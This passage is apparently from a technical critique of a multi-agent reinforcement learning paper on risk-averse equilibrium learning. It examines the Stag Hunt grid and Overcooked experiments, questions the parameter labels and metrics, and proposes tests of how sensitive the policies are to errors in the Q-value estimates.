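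### Stag Hunt on a grid

Gonzales and colleagues tested their algorithm, RQRE-OVI, in two environments. They compared it at several values of τ with NQ-OVI, which is the Nash algorithm of Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo, and with QRE-OVI, which uses entropy but no risk aversion. All agents trained for 5,000 episodes.

The first environment is Stag Hunt played on a 9 × 9 grid in episodes of 75 steps. Four stags stand in the corners, and four hares stand next to the agents' starting positions. An agent picks up an animal by walking over it. When two agents carrying animals are next to each other and at least one chooses to interact, they receive the payoffs above and return to the start without their animals.

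When playing with their training partners, agents with τ of 0.5 or more learned to hunt stag and reached team returns near 60. Agents with τ of 0.05 or less hunted hare and reached about 20. NQ-OVI and QRE-OVI also moved towards hunting stag, with returns in between.

The choice of animal does not fully explain this gap. A joint stag hunt earns the team 8 and a joint hare hunt earns it 4. If nearly all interactions were of one kind, a return of 60 means about 7.5 interactions per episode and a return of 20 means about 5, so the hare hunters interacted less often even though the hares were closer. At the stag hunters' rate, they would have earned 30.

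Neither outcome is risk-dominant in the payoff table, although the paper describes hunting hare as the risk-dominant one. Against a partner who hunts stag half the time, hunting stag and hunting hare both give an average payoff of 2. Any risk aversion then favours hare, and the walk to the corners may do so too.

The τ labels in these results run against the paper's own formula, in which a larger τ means more caution. Its appendices contain both readings. To see which one fits, we solved the one-shot Stag Hunt for the RQE with λ = 0.1:

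| Penalty | Hunting stag is an equilibrium at | Hunting hare is an equilibrium at |
|---|---|---|
| KL/τ, as in the formula | Every τ tested | Every τ tested |
| τ × KL | τ = 0.5 and 1 only | Every τ tested |

Only the second row matches the change in the returns, so the agents labelled with a small τ were probably the cautious ones. A label of 0.01 would then correspond to τ = 100 in the formula. The regularisation parameter ε is probably inverted too. The paper gives it as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another, and defines λ as 1/ε, which would make λ 20 or 10. With λ that large, the one-shot hunters would choose between stag and hare almost at random, and agents could hardly have learned to walk to the corners. If ε is λ itself, the results make sense, and the table is the same whether the value is 0.05 or 0.1.

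This affects QRE-OVI. In the one-shot game without risk aversion, the QRE is unique only if λ is at least 1. At λ = 0.05 or 0.1 there are three equilibria, so entropy had not removed the choice between stag and hare. The door game is already a counterexample to Gonzales and colleagues' claim that the QRE is unique at every level of regularisation.

In the next test, the partner followed its trained policy, but at each step it had a set probability of taking one fixed action instead, such as moving in a particular direction. Retention is the return at a given noise level divided by the return without noise. The hare hunters kept most of their return at all noise levels, but retention fell sharply for the stag hunters, including those trained with NQ-OVI and QRE-OVI.

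High retention does not imply a high return. Agents that start with a return of 60 would have to lose two thirds of it to fall to the level of agents that start at 20. In the one-shot game with 30% noise, the stag hunter keeps 70% of its payoff and the hare hunter keeps 100%, but the stag hunter still earns more (2.8 compared with 2).

### Overcooked

In the second environment, a small kitchen from the video game Overcooked, two agents make and deliver onion soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it with a plate and take it to a counter, all within 100 steps. Each delivery gives both agents a reward of 20, and intermediate tasks give smaller rewards. The kitchen is so cramped that the agents can easily block each other.

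With familiar partners, RQRE-OVI and QRE-OVI reached medium to high returns. Gonzales and colleagues write in the main text that NQ-OVI learned more slowly and ended notably lower, but in the caption to the same results they describe its returns as "similar or slightly lower". They attribute the gap to inconsistent choices between Nash equilibria, which would disrupt the division of labour. This is plausible, but they did not count how often the Nash solver switched between equilibria.

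The agents differed more clearly when their partners were perturbed. At 30% noise, agents with moderate risk aversion kept 60–80% of their return, while NQ-OVI, QRE-OVI and the RQRE-OVI agents with higher τ kept less than 40%. When a partner loses 30% of its steps, the pair still has 85% of its combined steps, so a drop below 40% suggests that the agents also got in each other's way or waited for help that did not come.

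The last test paired agents that were trained with different algorithms and had not played together before. The RQRE-OVI agent earned at least as much as its partner in nearly all pairings. At moderate risk levels, it earned about 2–3 times as much as an NQ-OVI partner, with the best results around τ = 0.01.

Since both agents receive the same reward of 20 for a delivery, this advantage must come from the intermediate tasks. The settings list 3 for each onion placed in the pot, 4 for picking up a plate, 8 for picking up the soup and 6 for completing a delivery, which makes 27 per soup. An agent that did all the work would earn 47 while its partner earned 20, a ratio of 2.35. A higher ratio requires rewards for work that never led to a delivery. The ratio therefore shows which agent did more of the rewarded work, and a pair with a very unequal ratio may deliver no more soup than one that shares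 the work equally. The pair's total return would be a better measure of cooperation.

QRE-OVI did about as well as NQ-OVI with unseen partners. Gonzales and colleagues conclude that bounded rationality alone does not explain the improvement and that risk aversion is the main cause. Their comparison supports this only for the one level of entropy regularisation they used, so stronger regularisation might still help.

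The caption to the training curves mentions five random seeds, but the appendix describes a single seed, with 200 evaluation games for each test with perturbed or unseen partners. Those games show how much one trained pair's results vary, but not whether a new training run would give the same ranking. The Overcooked agents also fitted 685 weights to the latest 500 transitions, so the data did not constrain at least 185 directions in the space of weights. The regression's penalty on large weights determined the estimates in those directions, and the agents could not reach the accuracy that the stability bound assumes.

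### How to measure the Lipschitz constant

Neither testing with a perturbed partner nor testing with an unseen one measures how sensitive policies are to errors in Q̂. Perturbing the partner changes only the partner's behaviour, while the agent's Q-values and policy stay fixed. Unseen partners have different Q-values but also use a different algorithm, so the test cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

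A direct measurement could start from the trained agents of the same experiments:

1. Save Q̂ at the end of training and choose a few thousand states. Some should come from normal play, some from play with perturbed partners, and some from parts of the grid that the agents seldom visit.
2. In each state, add an error of size δ to the stage game, solve it again with the same solver, and divide the ℓ1 change in the policies by δ.
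3. Repeat this for errors from, say, 0.01% to 10% of the range of the Q-values. If the policy has a finite Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio levels off as δ shrinks. If the policy jumps at a tie, the ratio grows like 1/δ in states close enough to the tie.
4. Vary λ and τ separately, and include the Nash solver for comparison.

Random errors would usually miss the worst cases. In the door game, each robot's table has four entries, and the policies move furthest when all eight errors favour the same door. If each error is +δ or −δ at random, this happens on average once in 128 attempts. With six actions per agent there are 72 entries, and random search would almost never find the worst pattern. For small errors, one can compute the most damaging pattern directly by differentiating the equilibrium conditions. Nair measured the corresponding constant for a single agent by perturbing softmax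 policies in CartPole.

The solver should also start from several initial policies. If it reaches different equilibria of the same table, the stage game has more than one equilibrium, and a low ratio from a single starting point would be misleading. The solver in these experiments runs at most 100 rounds of fixed-point iteration. This iteration can cycle instead of converging, even when the equilibrium is unique, and the policy then also depends on the round at which the solver stops.

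A second experiment would test how this sensitivity affects play by training ten pairs of agents with the same algorithm but different random seeds, then matching each agent with partners from the other nine pairs. If differences in Q̂ cause agents to fail with new partners, the loss in team return should grow with the distance between the partners' policies, and should shrink as λ rises above the point where the stage games have a single equilibrium. The results must also include each pair's return when its two agents play together, since agents that act at random would lose nothing by changing partners.
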